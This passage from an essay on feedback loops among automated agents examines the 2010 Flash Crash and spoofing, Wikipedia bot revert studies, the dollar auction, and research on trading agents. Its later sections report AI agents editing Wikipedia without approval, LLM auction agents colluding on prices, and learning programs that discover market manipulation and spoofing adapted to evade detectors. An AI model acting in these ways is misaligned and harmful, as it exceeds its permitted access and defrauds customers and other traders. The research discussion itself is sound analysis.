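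While still investigating, the regulators issued a report that highlighted one of about 250 firms that traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m., a firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51, according to FOW's trade-press article *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller had only posted offers for buyers to take and had never accepted other traders' prices. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen studied the order and found that about half of it was sold through such offers, while the rest was sold immediately at whatever price was available. The FIA Principal Traders Group (2010), which represents firms that trade with their own money, welcomed the regulators' later report and did not dispute the part about the order.

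The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. When volume is rising, a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will always account for less than 9% of the current minute's. Share of volume is also a poor measure of the mutual fund's impact when the same few firms are passing the same contracts back and forth, because those trades cancel out, while the fund only sold.

The point about the rising market is much harder to answer. The program sold more contracts after 2:45 than before, by the same rule, and the price went up, so its selling could have caused a crash only in a market where buyers were disappearing. CME Group's own explanation has a similar difficulty, because the news from Greece was no better at 3:08 than at 2:45. Bad news can explain the weak morning and perhaps the shortage of buyers, but not a price that fell 5% and recovered within 36 minutes. If neither the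 order nor the news was sufficient, much of the steep fall is left to be explained by how traders and programs reacted to one another, though CME Group did not draw that conclusion.

### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen have a different explanation, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*. US investors could trade the same shares on many exchanges, and could follow the S&P 500 through either the E-mini or SPY. When a large seller pushes the price down on one exchange, arbitrageurs buy there and sell elsewhere, which in effect lets the seller reach buyers on the other exchanges too. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can only reach the buyers on that exchange, and a sale that would have lowered the price slightly can make it collapse.

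There are signs that this happened. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) describes how prices for the same thing began to differ between markets seconds before the crash, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares that fell most. 3M quotes on an exchange called BATS drifted away from those elsewhere just before the share price collapsed. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

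The order of events is good evidence, but it is not conclusive. Quotes from different exchanges reach traders with small delays, so a fast-moving price will appear to differ between exchanges even if every arbitrageur is still trading. Arbitrageurs may also have stopped because they saw trouble coming, in which case the broken links were a symptom. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

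Their explanation attributes less of the fall, at least in its first moments, to mutual reaction than the official one does. In their account, part of the trouble was that programs in one market had stopped responding to prices in another. But if wild prices made the arbitrageurs withdraw, the withdrawal was itself a reaction that made prices wilder. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises a theory by Cespa and Foucault that describes such a loop. Dealers in one asset learn from the prices of others. When those prices become unreliable, the dealers take fewer risks, which makes their own prices less reliable for everyone else.

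### Navinder Sarao

Nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. A large false order to sell makes it look as though many people want to sell. Other traders lower their prices, and the spoofer buys at the lower price and cancels the false order.

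Sarao used a program that kept several large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they almost never traded. According to the US complaint, these orders were worth about $170 to $200 million on 6 May and at times made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders in the E-mini. The program changed or replaced them over 19,000 times that day. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in jail.

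When Sarao was arrested, the CFTC said he had contributed to the crash (Fox Business, *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*). CME Group (2015) offered to review any new information, but repeated that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That description fits poorly with the regulators' report, which begins its account of the crash with a futures order.

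The guilty plea proves that Sarao spoofed the market, but not that his spoofing made much difference on 6 May. He switched the program off at about 2:40, several minutes before the lowest price, and used similar methods on many other days without such a crash. The false orders may have helped to reduce the number of buyers in the early afternoon, but it is hard to see how they could have caused the last five minutes of the fall.

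Orders that never trade can move a price only through other traders' reactions, so any effect these orders had came from those reactions. This part of the crash was therefore mutual reaction but not an accident, because one person was deliberately feeding false information to programs that were bound to respond to it.

### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Similar events in two of the world's largest markets suggest that the 6 May crash did not depend on one careless order or one spoofer. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and bounced back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so this was a flash rally. Five US agencies investigated and found no single cause, as they reported in their *Joint Staff Report* of July 2015. Disappointing retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but nothing happened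 at 9:33 to explain the move. High-frequency firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but traded in smaller amounts, while banks offered worse prices and at moments stopped offering to sell. As in 2010, trading volume was very high even though few orders were waiting to be filled.

Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and soon regained most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, published a report the following January that found several causes. One was the hour, when few experienced traders were at work. Some of the others were feedback loops. Banks that had sold options on sterling had to sell more of the currency as it fell, to limit their losses, and the fall set off stop orders. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's safeguards paused trading in sterling futures, but the main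 currency market had no such pause. Some dealers there relied on the futures price to set their own, and stopped quoting when it disappeared.

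## The view that most fights between bots are not conflicts

Unlike traders in a flash crash, the bots that edit Wikipedia do not compete with one another. Volunteers write them all to improve the same encyclopedia, through chores such as correcting spelling, removing vandalism and repairing links. Yet the bots undo large numbers of one another's edits, and researchers disagree about whether this counts as fighting.

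### Counting reverts

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. In a revert, one editor undoes another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the article. Software can find reverts in any language by turning the full text of each version into a short code and checking whether it matches the code of an earlier version. The study treated each revert as aimed at whoever had made the first edit after the restored version.

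Tsvetkova and colleagues searched for account names containing some spelling of "bot", added accounts with official bot status and checked doubtful ones by hand, which left 1,549 bots. They excluded vandals and reverts between a bot and its owner.

Over the decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Bots averaged 185 reverts of other bots on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia.

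Bots edit far more than people do, which makes them look far more quarrelsome in these averages. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves wrote that the higher number for bots "does not mean that bots fight more than humans". On English Wikipedia, about 2 in every 1,000 bot edits reverted another bot, compared with 79 in every 1,000 human edits that reverted another human. The 319 English bots in the comparison made about 33,000 such reverts in ten years, while the 4.1 million humans made nearly 13 million.

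The case for calling the reverts fighting rested more on their pattern. Among pairs of English bots with at least one revert between them, 46% had reverts in both directions, compared with 9% of human pairs. Bots also reverted each other more slowly and persistently, typically with a month between reverts, and some pairs continued for years. The gaps between human reverts clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that well-meaning bots could end up in "continuous disagreement", wasting resources. Most of the reverts they found came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that this conflict had since ended, because a shared database called Wikidata began to take over those links in 2013.

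Reverts were a reasonable place to start, because repeated reverts among human editors are a good sign of a dispute. *Dynamics of Disagreement*, by three of the study's four authors, had already acknowledged that a revert need not have a social motive, though it suggested that consistent patterns of reverts could signal hostility. Nobody had yet checked whether these patterns meant the same thing when bots produced them.

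### What the bots were doing

Halfaker, a researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, raised this objection in a June 2017 review, part of *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017). Geiger and Halfaker (2017), both Wikipedia volunteers for more than ten years, gave the full reply that November in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They collected every revert between bots in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, then read individual cases to see what the bots had been doing.

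One of their cases concerns the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In July 2008 an editor renamed it, replacing the hyphen with a longer dash. The old title became a redirect, a page that sends readers to the article. In February 2009 a second editor put spaces around the dash. The redirect now led to another redirect, and within five hours a bot called Xqbot pointed it straight to the article. In September a third editor removed the spaces, and another bot, DarknessBot, corrected the redirect again. Because the article had returned to its earlier title, the redirect now contained the same text as before Xqbot's edit, so by the usual definition DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot.

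The two bots were running the same code for this task, so Xqbot would have made the identical edit if it had acted first in September. Only the editors who renamed the article could be said to disagree, and even they may just have been following a change in the style guide.

Other reverts are planned. When an administrator locks a page against editing for a week, one bot adds a notice and another removes it when the week is over. Removing the notice restores the earlier text, so it counts as a revert. The same happens when one bot marks an article as having no links from other pages and another removes the mark once somebody adds a link.

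The timing of the reverts fits this explanation. Half of the 561,936 reverts between bots on articles came more than 62 days after the original edit. In about 94% of cases, it was the only time either bot reverted the other on that article. Both findings are hard to reconcile with fighting, and the second also means that most of these reverts were not part of a feedback loop between the two bots on that page.

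This is compatible with the finding that 46% of English bot pairs reverted each other in both directions, because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker followed each pair separately on each page. Two bots that repair redirects on thousands of pages will eventually revert each other in both directions, and may do so for years, without ever contesting the same page.

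### Sorting half a million reverts

Geiger and Halfaker could not read every edit, so they sorted edits by the short summary that accompanies each one. Bots on English Wikipedia have to describe what they are doing in these summaries, and bots with the same task tend to use similar words. They read cases to identify a type of task, wrote a search pattern for its summaries, and checked a random sample of the matches. They repeated this with the edits that were still unsorted and ended up with more than 60 patterns.

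Repairing redirects and maintaining language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts between bots on articles. On English Wikipedia, 45% of these reverts involved redirects, 49% involved language links, and 1.39% were part of fights that Geiger and Halfaker had identified. They estimated that real conflict made up no more than 4% of the reverts across all seven languages, even counting every unsorted revert and every one with "revert" in its summary as a fight.

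To get a closer estimate, the researchers kept only reverts made within 180 days by pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page. Removing routine tasks left 3,007 possible fights, or about 0.5% of all reverts between bots on articles.

The 0.5% figure is best read as an estimate of how often bots went back and forth fairly quickly, which is the behaviour that matters for feedback loops. It is not an upper limit. On English Wikipedia alone, the identified fights total about 3,400 reverts (1.39% of 244,793), and only 1,722 of these passed the filter. Some of the others may have been one-off clean-ups after a faulty bot that did not respond.

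The summaries can be wrong, because they contain whatever the owner programmed the bot to write, even when the bot is doing something else. CyberBot II, for example, wrote that it was rescuing sources while a bug was making it delete them. Geiger and Halfaker caught that case by other means, but similar malfunctions could have matched their patterns for routine work.

The sorting also depends on what counts as routine. A summary can show that a bot was updating language links, but not whether two bots doing so disagreed about where a link should lead. Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected that they sometimes did, because language editions had different naming rules. Geiger and Halfaker attributed these reverts to people renaming articles back and forth. About 16,500 of the reverts that passed the time and repetition filter involved language links. If all of them were real disagreements, the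 total would rise from 0.5% to about 3.5%.

The move to Wikidata makes the share of fights look smaller, because it set off a huge clean-up that produced many harmless reverts. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot spent 20 days deleting language links that the new database had made redundant. English Wikipedia had 99,694 reverts between bots on articles in 2013, about two-fifths of its total for the whole period. But leaving out that year would raise the share of identified fights on English Wikipedia only from 1.39% to 2.3% at most.

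Geiger and Halfaker could also have missed fights in which one bot undid only part of another's edit, since they counted only exact restorations. They knew English Wikipedia much better than the other editions, and nearly all the fights they identified were there. They also report that Wikipedians had already noticed and settled every conflict they examined, but fights that people notice are easier for researchers to find because they leave discussions behind.

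*Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a later paper by two students, Newcomb and Mangane, examined what four busy bots did on English Wikipedia in the first three weeks of January 2019. The students found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. This supports Geiger and Halfaker only a little, because the students counted only reverts made within 24 hours. If two bots typically take a month to respond to each other, the study would miss most of their fights.

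Despite these weaknesses, any plausible reading of the numbers supports the main result that the great majority of reverts between Wikipedia's bots were ordinary maintenance.

### The fights that were real

In July 2016 AnomieBOT and CyberBot II made 41 reverts in four days on the article "Foreign relations of the Central African Republic". CyberBot II was meant to find references with dead links and add a link to a saved copy in the Internet Archive, but a bug made it remove part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, put the missing part back, and CyberBot II then found the dead link again. The same thing happened on 14 other pages, for a total of 396 reverts. When several Wikipedians complained, CyberBot II's owner switched it off, fixed the bug and turned it back on.

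Mathbot and FrescoBot also made 41 reverts, but these were spread out from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot updated lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics daily. It wrote each link in a long form that gave the article's name twice, once as the destination and once as the display text. Every month or two, FrescoBot, which tidied up links, deleted the repetition, and Mathbot restored it at its next update. Readers saw the same words either way, which may be why nobody noticed for so long. The bots soon stopped reverting each other after somebody raised the matter.

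The owners had no quarrel in either case. CyberBot II's owner wanted working references as much as AnomieBOT's did, and neither Mathbot's owner nor FrescoBot's felt strongly about the long form of a link.

These were feedback loops, since each bot's edit triggered the other's, but they did not escalate. Each revert changed the same few characters as the one before, so the loop gain was exactly 1 and the twentieth round did no more damage to the page than the first. The pricing programs for the fly textbook, by contrast, raised the price by nearly 27% in every round. Bots that restore fixed text can fight indefinitely, but they only add pointless edits to the page's history.

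Another of Mathbot's behaviors did lead to a quarrel between people. Its lists linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a term. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links in articles, so other bots replaced them, and Mathbot put them back. When someone pointed this out, Mathbot's owner said the links helped mathematicians coordinate their work and asked for an exception. The other side refused. After dozens of people had debated for two months and written 17,500 words, the two sides agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in its public lists and keep separate lists, with the disputed links, for the mathematics editors.

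The two research groups now agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) wrote that bots that revert each other rarely disagree directly, and that most of these reverts are routine maintenance or reflect disputes between the bots' owners. But later that year, in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, Yasseri (2024) repeated that pairs of bots had reverted each other for years without anyone noticing, and did not mention Geiger and Halfaker's criticism. Mathbot and FrescoBot show that this can happen, but the evidence does not show that it was common.

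### How far the Wikipedia result extends

Wikipedia is a good place to find harmless collisions between bots, because its bots share a purpose and people have to approve them before they can edit articles. Both conditions may fail elsewhere, and the second is already under strain on Wikipedia, where OpenAI's agents attempted edits without approval in 2026, as Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported. Pricing and trading programs work for owners who compete, so a low rate of conflict among Wikipedia's bots is poor evidence of a low rate among these programs. Tsvetkova and colleagues even put high-frequency trading programs in their category of "malevolent" bots because of their effects on markets, though that seems too harsh for programs that on most days make it easier to buy and sell.

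Expected harm depends on how severe the events are as well as how rare they are. Almost every trading day passes without a flash crash, but regulators still investigated the one on 6 May 2010. The 0.5% figure is reassuring about Wikipedia mainly because the fights it includes were also small.

Floridi, who co-wrote the original study, drew a different lesson in *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (2017), David Sutcliffe's interview with him and Yasseri. Floridi found it disturbing that even simple programs designed to cooperate could produce messy results, and concluded that good intentions are not enough without rules that promote cooperation. Geiger and Halfaker's work weakens this argument by showing that most of the apparent mess was cooperation, but a few real conflicts, such as the CyberBot II case, are enough to support it.

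### Which cases count as conflict

The main cases come out differently under the everyday sense of conflict, which requires opposition, the broad sense that Hammond and colleagues use, and accidental conflict:

| Case | Everyday sense | Broad sense | Accidental conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly textbook | Hardly: at most, two sellers wanted the same customer | Yes, if it prevented a sale | Yes, if both sellers lost money |
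| Flash Crash | Mostly ordinary trading, apart from Sarao's spoofing | Yes, if it left traders needlessly worse off | Yes, if whole groups of traders lost, but not the spoofing |
| Redirect repairs | No, though people may have disagreed about titles | No | No |
| CyberBot II and AnomieBOT; Mathbot and FrescoBot | No | No, because the owners shared a goal | Yes, on a tiny scale |
| Mathbot's disputed links | Yes, once the owners argued | Yes | Only until people noticed |

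The broad sense of conflict leaves out CyberBot II and AnomieBOT, which may seem strange because they spent four days undoing each other's work. Hammond and colleagues would call this miscoordination, but only if the goals that count are the owners'. If a bot's goal is whatever its code makes it do, then the bots had opposing goals, since CyberBot II aimed to delete part of the reference and AnomieBOT aimed to restore it. Geiger and Halfaker argue for studying a bot and its developer as a unit, yet they too call this case a "task conflict" between the bots. Newcomb and Mangane say that most people would not call a malfunction a conflict.

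For bots this simple, the owners' goals are the better guide to whether a fight is a conflict. CyberBot II gained nothing from deleting references, and the deletions left its owner worse off. Deciding whose goals to go by would be harder with an agent that pursued its own goal and tried other means when blocked, because its owner might want peace while the agent kept trying to win.

Whether a fight is labelled a conflict or miscoordination matters in practice because the label affects the choice of remedy. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that shared standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict follows from the agents' incentives. Agents that maximise their own payoff will tend towards any action with a high enough payoff, even if their training was supposed to prevent it. On this view, fixing the bug would deal with CyberBot II, but a true conflict would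 require changing what the agents stand to gain.

To choose a remedy, it is more useful to ask whether the owners would stop if someone told them what their programs were doing than whether the case is a conflict in the everyday sense. The everyday sense would class both CyberBot II and most of the Flash Crash as trouble without enemies. CyberBot II's owner stopped at once. Mathbot's owner stopped over the long links but defended the disputed ones, so the editors had to negotiate. The textbook sellers could have stopped with little loss, but they had little to gain by checking. In the Flash Crash, a trading firm that understood exactly what was happening might have sold even faster, to get out before the others did.

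## The view that better judgement would end such loops

The spiral in the textbook's price apparently ended because somebody at profnath looked at the price, which took no special skill. On this view, the programs ran away because they were too simple to detect the spiral, and a more capable agent would have done what the person did, but sooner.

### Why an agent with judgement might stop

The least demanding form of judgement is the "sanity check" that Eisen found missing from both programs. The program compares each new price with a rough estimate of what the item could be worth, and withholds the price or alerts a person when the two are far apart. This requires no information about the rival program. But the check works late, because a price has to become absurd before it fails.

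An agent that understood why the price was rising could have acted within days. Eisen worked out both rules from outside by reloading a web page. Bordeebook's program could have run an experiment that Eisen could not, by leaving its price alone for a day or two. If profnath's price then stopped rising too, that would have shown that bordeebook's increases were driving it, and holding the price there would have ended the spiral.

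Better judgement could also have ended the loop between CyberBot II and AnomieBOT on Wikipedia. An agent that read the page's history would have seen that it was making the same repair for the tenth time, and could have written to the other bot's owner. Both owners wanted working references, so a message would probably have been enough.

Some researchers expect judgement to help in financial markets too. Ouyang and Sui (2026), who studied AI agents in experimental asset markets in *Dissecting AI Trading*, suggest "educating" such traders through their prompts to anchor on fundamentals (what an asset is worth apart from its recent price movements) so that bubbles do not form. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) published an interview about an experiment in which AI investors could withdraw their money early. The interviewee called language models the "safer choice" for financial stability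 because their decisions stay closer to economic theory and they don't overreact. Q-learning agents, by contrast, often all withdrew together because their trial-and-error training had rewarded it.

All of this assumes that an agent that sees the loop will want to leave it. That is a safe assumption for the textbook sellers, since neither was earning anything from a price in the millions. It is much less safe when the first agent to stop would lose a lot by doing so.

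### The dollar auction

Martin Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) illustrates this problem with an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar bill, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay and gets nothing.

Suppose bids rise in five-cent steps, and Alice has bid 90 cents when Bob bids 95. If she stops, she loses 90 cents. If she bids a dollar and Bob stops, she breaks even. Bob now stands to lose 95 cents, so he would rather bid $1.05, which loses him only five cents if Alice stops. The same comparison applies once bids pass a dollar, even at $3.

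Alice loses what she has already bid whether or not she stops, so only the extra cost of a raise matters. Each raise adds ten cents to her bid and wins her a dollar if Bob stops. Raising is therefore worthwhile whenever she thinks he is more than 10% likely to stop. She can easily believe this about someone who is already losing money, and Bob can believe the same about her.

Each raise in the dollar auction sets off another of the same size, so the loop gain is 1, as it was when Wikipedia's bots undid each other's edits. The bots lost almost nothing by continuing, whereas the bidders' costs grow with every round. Once the bids pass 50 cents, even the winner would have done better by agreeing at the start to split the dollar. If only the bidders count as parties, this is an accidental conflict, though the auctioneer gains a lot from it.

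Shubik recommended playing the dollar auction at parties, when spirits are high and nobody is calculating much. According to Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), a blog post that quotes the original article at length, Shubik found that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon". Bidders who are sober and experienced in business may not do much better. *Competitive Escalation and Interventions* describes experiments in which most people, including experienced managers, bid more than €10 for €10 unless the researchers intervened.

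### O'Neill's solution

Fifteen years after Shubik's article, *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) showed that fully rational bidders could avoid escalation. In its example, two players each have $2.50, and both know it. They bid in multiples of five cents and can raise by as much as they like. The first player should open at 60 cents and the second should not bid, so the first gains 40 cents and the second loses nothing.

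The reasoning works backward from the final bid. The prize is only a dollar, so no player should add a dollar or more to their own bid, and the largest sensible raise is 95 cents. Suppose one player has bid $1.55. If the rival bids higher, this player can add 95 cents to reach $2.50, which the rival doesn't have the money to top. The rival could bid $2.50 first, but from any bid below $1.55 that would mean adding at least a dollar. The rival should therefore quit and let the $1.55 bid win.

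The same argument works one stage earlier. A player at 60 cents can answer any raise by jumping to $1.55, again for 95 cents. A rival who has bid less than 60 cents would have to add at least a dollar to reach $1.55, and so should quit. Opening at 55 cents would be a mistake, because the rival could then bid 60 cents and take the winning position.

For other budgets, the opening bid is what remains after subtracting 95 cents repeatedly until 95 cents or less is left. Party guests are unlikely to work this out, but a program could do it instantly. O'Neill concluded that the game is "not innately a trap" and catches only players who bid irrationally. The case for judgement is that if rational players never bid against each other, escalation is a mistake that better players won't make.

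### What the solution needs

O'Neill's bidders cannot make deals or threats. They do not bid if bidding and not bidding would leave them equally well off. They know each other's budgets exactly, choose without randomness and care only about their own money. Small departures from some of these conditions bring escalation back.

The right opening bid is very sensitive to the players' budgets. If both players have $2.85, the first should open at 95 cents, but if both have $2.90, the first should open at five cents.

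Suppose Alice has $2.90 and Bob has $2.85, and each wrongly assumes that the other has the same amount. Alice calculates that the winning positions are five cents, $1.00, $1.95 and $2.90. Bob calculates that they are 95 cents, $1.90 and $2.85. Alice opens at five cents and expects Bob not to bid. Bob bids 95 cents and expects her to quit. She bids $1.00, he bids $1.90, she bids $1.95, he bids $2.85, and she ends the auction with $2.90. Every bid after the first adds 95 cents to the bidder's total, and the bidder expects it to win the dollar. Together they pay $5.75, although each reasoned correctly from a belief about the other's money that was wrong by five cents.

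Real bidders would become suspicious after the first surprise, but Alice still would not know whether Bob is richer than she thought, has miscalculated or is stubborn, and her best move depends on which it is. Gabrielle Demange proved in 1992 that if the players are unsure of each other's strength, the only stable outcome may involve escalation, according to *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015).

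This is awkward for automated agents, because their owners have good reasons to keep spending limits secret. A rival that knows an agent will never go above $200 can plan around that figure.

Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, found equilibria with escalation once players may choose at random. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone, so neither is being foolish. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, describe one for an auction with no budget limit, in which bids can rise only by a fixed step δ. If the prize is worth *v*, the trailing bidder of two raises with probability 1 − 2δ/*v*. For a dollar prize and five-cent steps, each trailing bidder raises 90% of the time and stops 10% of the time, and a 10% chance that the opponent will stop is exactly enough for a raise to break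 even.

If two players follow this rule after opening bids of five and ten cents, they make nine more raises on average and pay $1.05 between them. In about one auction in seven, the winner alone pays more than a dollar. But the two players together pay $3 or more in only about one auction in twenty. If Shubik's guests were also bidding in small steps, rational play would rarely have produced the totals Shubik thought common, so O'Neill was probably right that ordinary human error explains a lot of what happens at parties.

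With a third bidder, better play can even keep the contest going. Ødegaard and Zheng found equilibria in which the second-place bidder holds back to let the third-place bidder overtake the leader. Once the top two have emerged, all three do better on average than if the third had dropped out.

Without a budget limit, the auction has no last move, which is where O'Neill's reasoning starts. Some theorists had concluded that it is sensible never to bid in an endless auction. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2009) argues that this cannot be an equilibrium, because if Bob is certain to stay out, Alice can win the prize with a single small bid. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) goes further and holds that escalation requires an infinite game. That seems too strong, since Alice and Bob escalated with less than $3 each.

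### Bidders who want to beat each other

O'Neill's players do not care what happens to their opponent. Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, in *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, studied bidders who do. Each one maximises

(1 − α) × own profit − α × rival's profit

where α runs from 0, for a bidder who cares only about money, to 1, for one who cares only about hurting the other. If α is at least ½ for both, the best strategy for each is to keep raising by one step until the remaining budget equals the prize, and then to bid everything. With $2.50 each, one ends up paying $2.50 and the other $1.50, so a dollar sells for $4. If both are below ½, the auction usually ends after a single bid, much as O'Neill said.

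The owner of a pricing tool can make it spiteful without meaning to. At α = ½, the formula equals half the difference between the two profits, so an owner who rewards an agent only for how much more profit it makes than a competitor has given it the goal of a strongly spiteful bidder. Better judgement would not restrain this agent, because spending $2.50 on a dollar serves its goal.

O'Neill's strategy can also become a liability against such an opponent. In the 2015 study, Waniek and colleagues matched a spiteful bidder with an unsuspecting one who followed O'Neill's strategy. With equal budgets, a strongly spiteful bidder could almost always make the other spend most of its money, and still won the prize. A bidder interested only in causing losses did more damage when it had the smaller budget, because it could draw its opponent into spending more than that whole budget.

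### Talking and quitting

The players could talk to each other, although O'Neill's rules forbid it. Conversable Economist suggests that they agree to stop bidding and share the dollar, backing the agreement with a threat to raise the bid straight to a dollar if the other player bids again. If negotiation fails, the post recommends quitting early and letting the less rational player have the prize.

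Both are good advice for a single auction. Quitting early limits the damage, but the stubborn player then wins cheaply. The economist John Kay, whom the post quotes, observes that the player who holds out longest loses less and is usually not the rational one. If an agent meets the same rivals every day and is known for giving way, they will start more fights with it.

Talking creates a different problem because it can harm whoever benefits from the competition. A channel that lets two agents call off a bidding war also lets them agree on a price, and *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that language models colluded when they could message each other during a simulated auction. This matters little in the dollar auction, where collusion would hurt only the auctioneer, but in most markets it would hurt the customers.

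### Agents that profit from the loop

As Eisen watched the fly book's price climb, he and the people he spoke to began thinking about how to exploit two sellers whose prices they could predict to five significant digits. Pushing the spiral further would have gained them little, because nobody was buying at those prices. But when other people do trade at the distorted price, an agent that understands the loop may do best by reinforcing it.

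In 1990 J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann described a market in which well-informed speculators make prices less stable. Economists had often assumed that such speculators calm a market, because they buy what is underpriced and sell what is overpriced. In the market the four described, however, some investors follow trends, buying after a price has risen and selling after it has fallen. A speculator who receives good news early knows that a rise today will bring these investors in tomorrow, and so buys more than the news justifies, planning to sell to them.

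In a simplified version of their model, news makes a share worth $10 more, and trend-followers add 50 cents to the price in the next period for every dollar it has already risen. Without early speculators, the price rises by $10 only when the news becomes public, and stays there. If speculators buy early, the price after the announcement is up by $10 plus half of the earlier rise. Speculators who foresee this keep buying until the earlier rise equals that total, which happens at $20, because 20 = 10 + ½ × 20. Once the share's true value is beyond doubt, the price falls by $10, and the trend-followers who bought at the top take the loss.

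In general, news worth *d* moves the price by *d* / (1 − *g*), where *g* is the strength of the trend-following. If *g* is 0.8, news worth $10 moves the price by $50. The speculators make no mistakes, and the bubble exists only because they anticipated it.

De Long and colleagues assumed that their speculators could work all this out. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have tested whether learning programs can find a similar strategy for themselves and follow it together. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Dou, outlines the design. Their market contains trend-followers, arbitrageurs with limited means to trade against a wrong price, and a few informed speculators. The speculators can profit by buying together until the price is far too high and then selling together, or by doing the reverse.

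This is hard to sustain because each speculator is tempted to sell before the others once the bubble is large. And if one stops cooperating before then, the others have no good way to punish it. Human traders would normally need to talk to each other to overcome these problems, and regulators look for evidence of that talk.

The speculators in the simulations were reinforcement-learning programs, which try out actions and repeat the profitable ones. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) compares two kinds. A "reactive" program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it after every trade. A planning program also takes into account how its current trades will affect later situations. The planning programs learned to respond to a real increase in an asset's value by pushing the price well above it and then selling until the price came back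 down, at the trend-followers' expense. The reactive programs did not. In slides for the same work, Goldstein (2026) calls the fall in price a "crash-like reversal".

The programs never communicated, and nobody had told them to manipulate anything. They relied on price triggers, which are rules that change how they all trade when the price passes a threshold. The destabilising pattern took hold when trend-following was strong.

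This comparison is the most direct evidence against the judgement view, since adding foresight to the programs made prices less stable, but it was made only within a model. Goldstein argues that such experiments transfer to real markets better than experiments on people do, because being in a laboratory does not change how a program behaves. That may be true, but the researchers also chose the market conditions, including the number of speculators and how persistently trend-followers chase prices. Real investors might stop chasing prices if they kept losing money. Teaching traders to anchor on fundamentals, as Ouyang and Sui propose, would directly address this behaviour, but it would have to reach most trend-followers, since a few planners are enough to exploit the rest.

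An earlier paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that reactive programs in a simpler market often traded less aggressively than competition would predict, which raised their joint profits. When prices contained little random noise, the programs used price triggers to punish any program that traded more aggressively. When noise was high, they held back by accident, because a few bad results had led them to avoid aggressive trading permanently. Profits fell towards the competitive level only when noise was moderate. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Better judgement should end the second but would leave the first in place.

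Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the earlier paper's use of the word "collusion", since its authors deny any agreement, communication or intent. Brown has a point. The choice of word makes no difference to whoever loses on the trades, but it could matter a great deal in court.

Other research finds that an agent can learn to distort prices on its own. Hammond and colleagues describe a program trained only to maximise profit that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that other traders rely on. They also cite work showing that spoofing can adapt to evade increasingly good detectors, but becomes less effective as it adapts. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) compares a learning agent with a conventional strategy that starts from the right model of the market but has to estimate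 that model's parameters from limited data. It concludes that learning algorithms can exploit the way large trades move prices, and that their designers need to choose rewards carefully to prevent unintended manipulation.

### Which loops judgement removes

Whether better judgement would end a loop depends more on how much an agent would lose by stopping first than on how clever it is. The textbook sellers and the Wikipedia bots would have lost almost nothing, and any one of them could have ended its loop alone. Modest judgement is enough in such cases. A crude limit on price or repeated edits would catch many of them, and an agent that can recognise the cause of the loop should catch most of the others earlier.

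In contests like the dollar auction, judgement is most useful before the first bid, when an agent can still stay out or set a firm spending limit. The two claims programs that spent $2,000 arguing over a $100 invoice could have foreseen that cost at the start. After nine filings each, that money is already spent, and one more filing may be the best move available. Judgement can still end the contest if the two sides can make an agreement that each trusts the other to keep. Without such an agreement, an agent may go on paying even if it understands its situation.

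Judgement offers the least protection against these loops when an agent can profit from other traders' reactions or avoid a loss by acting first. The better such an agent predicts the others, the earlier it will buy or sell.

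## The view that speed and mutual reaction make capable agents more dangerous

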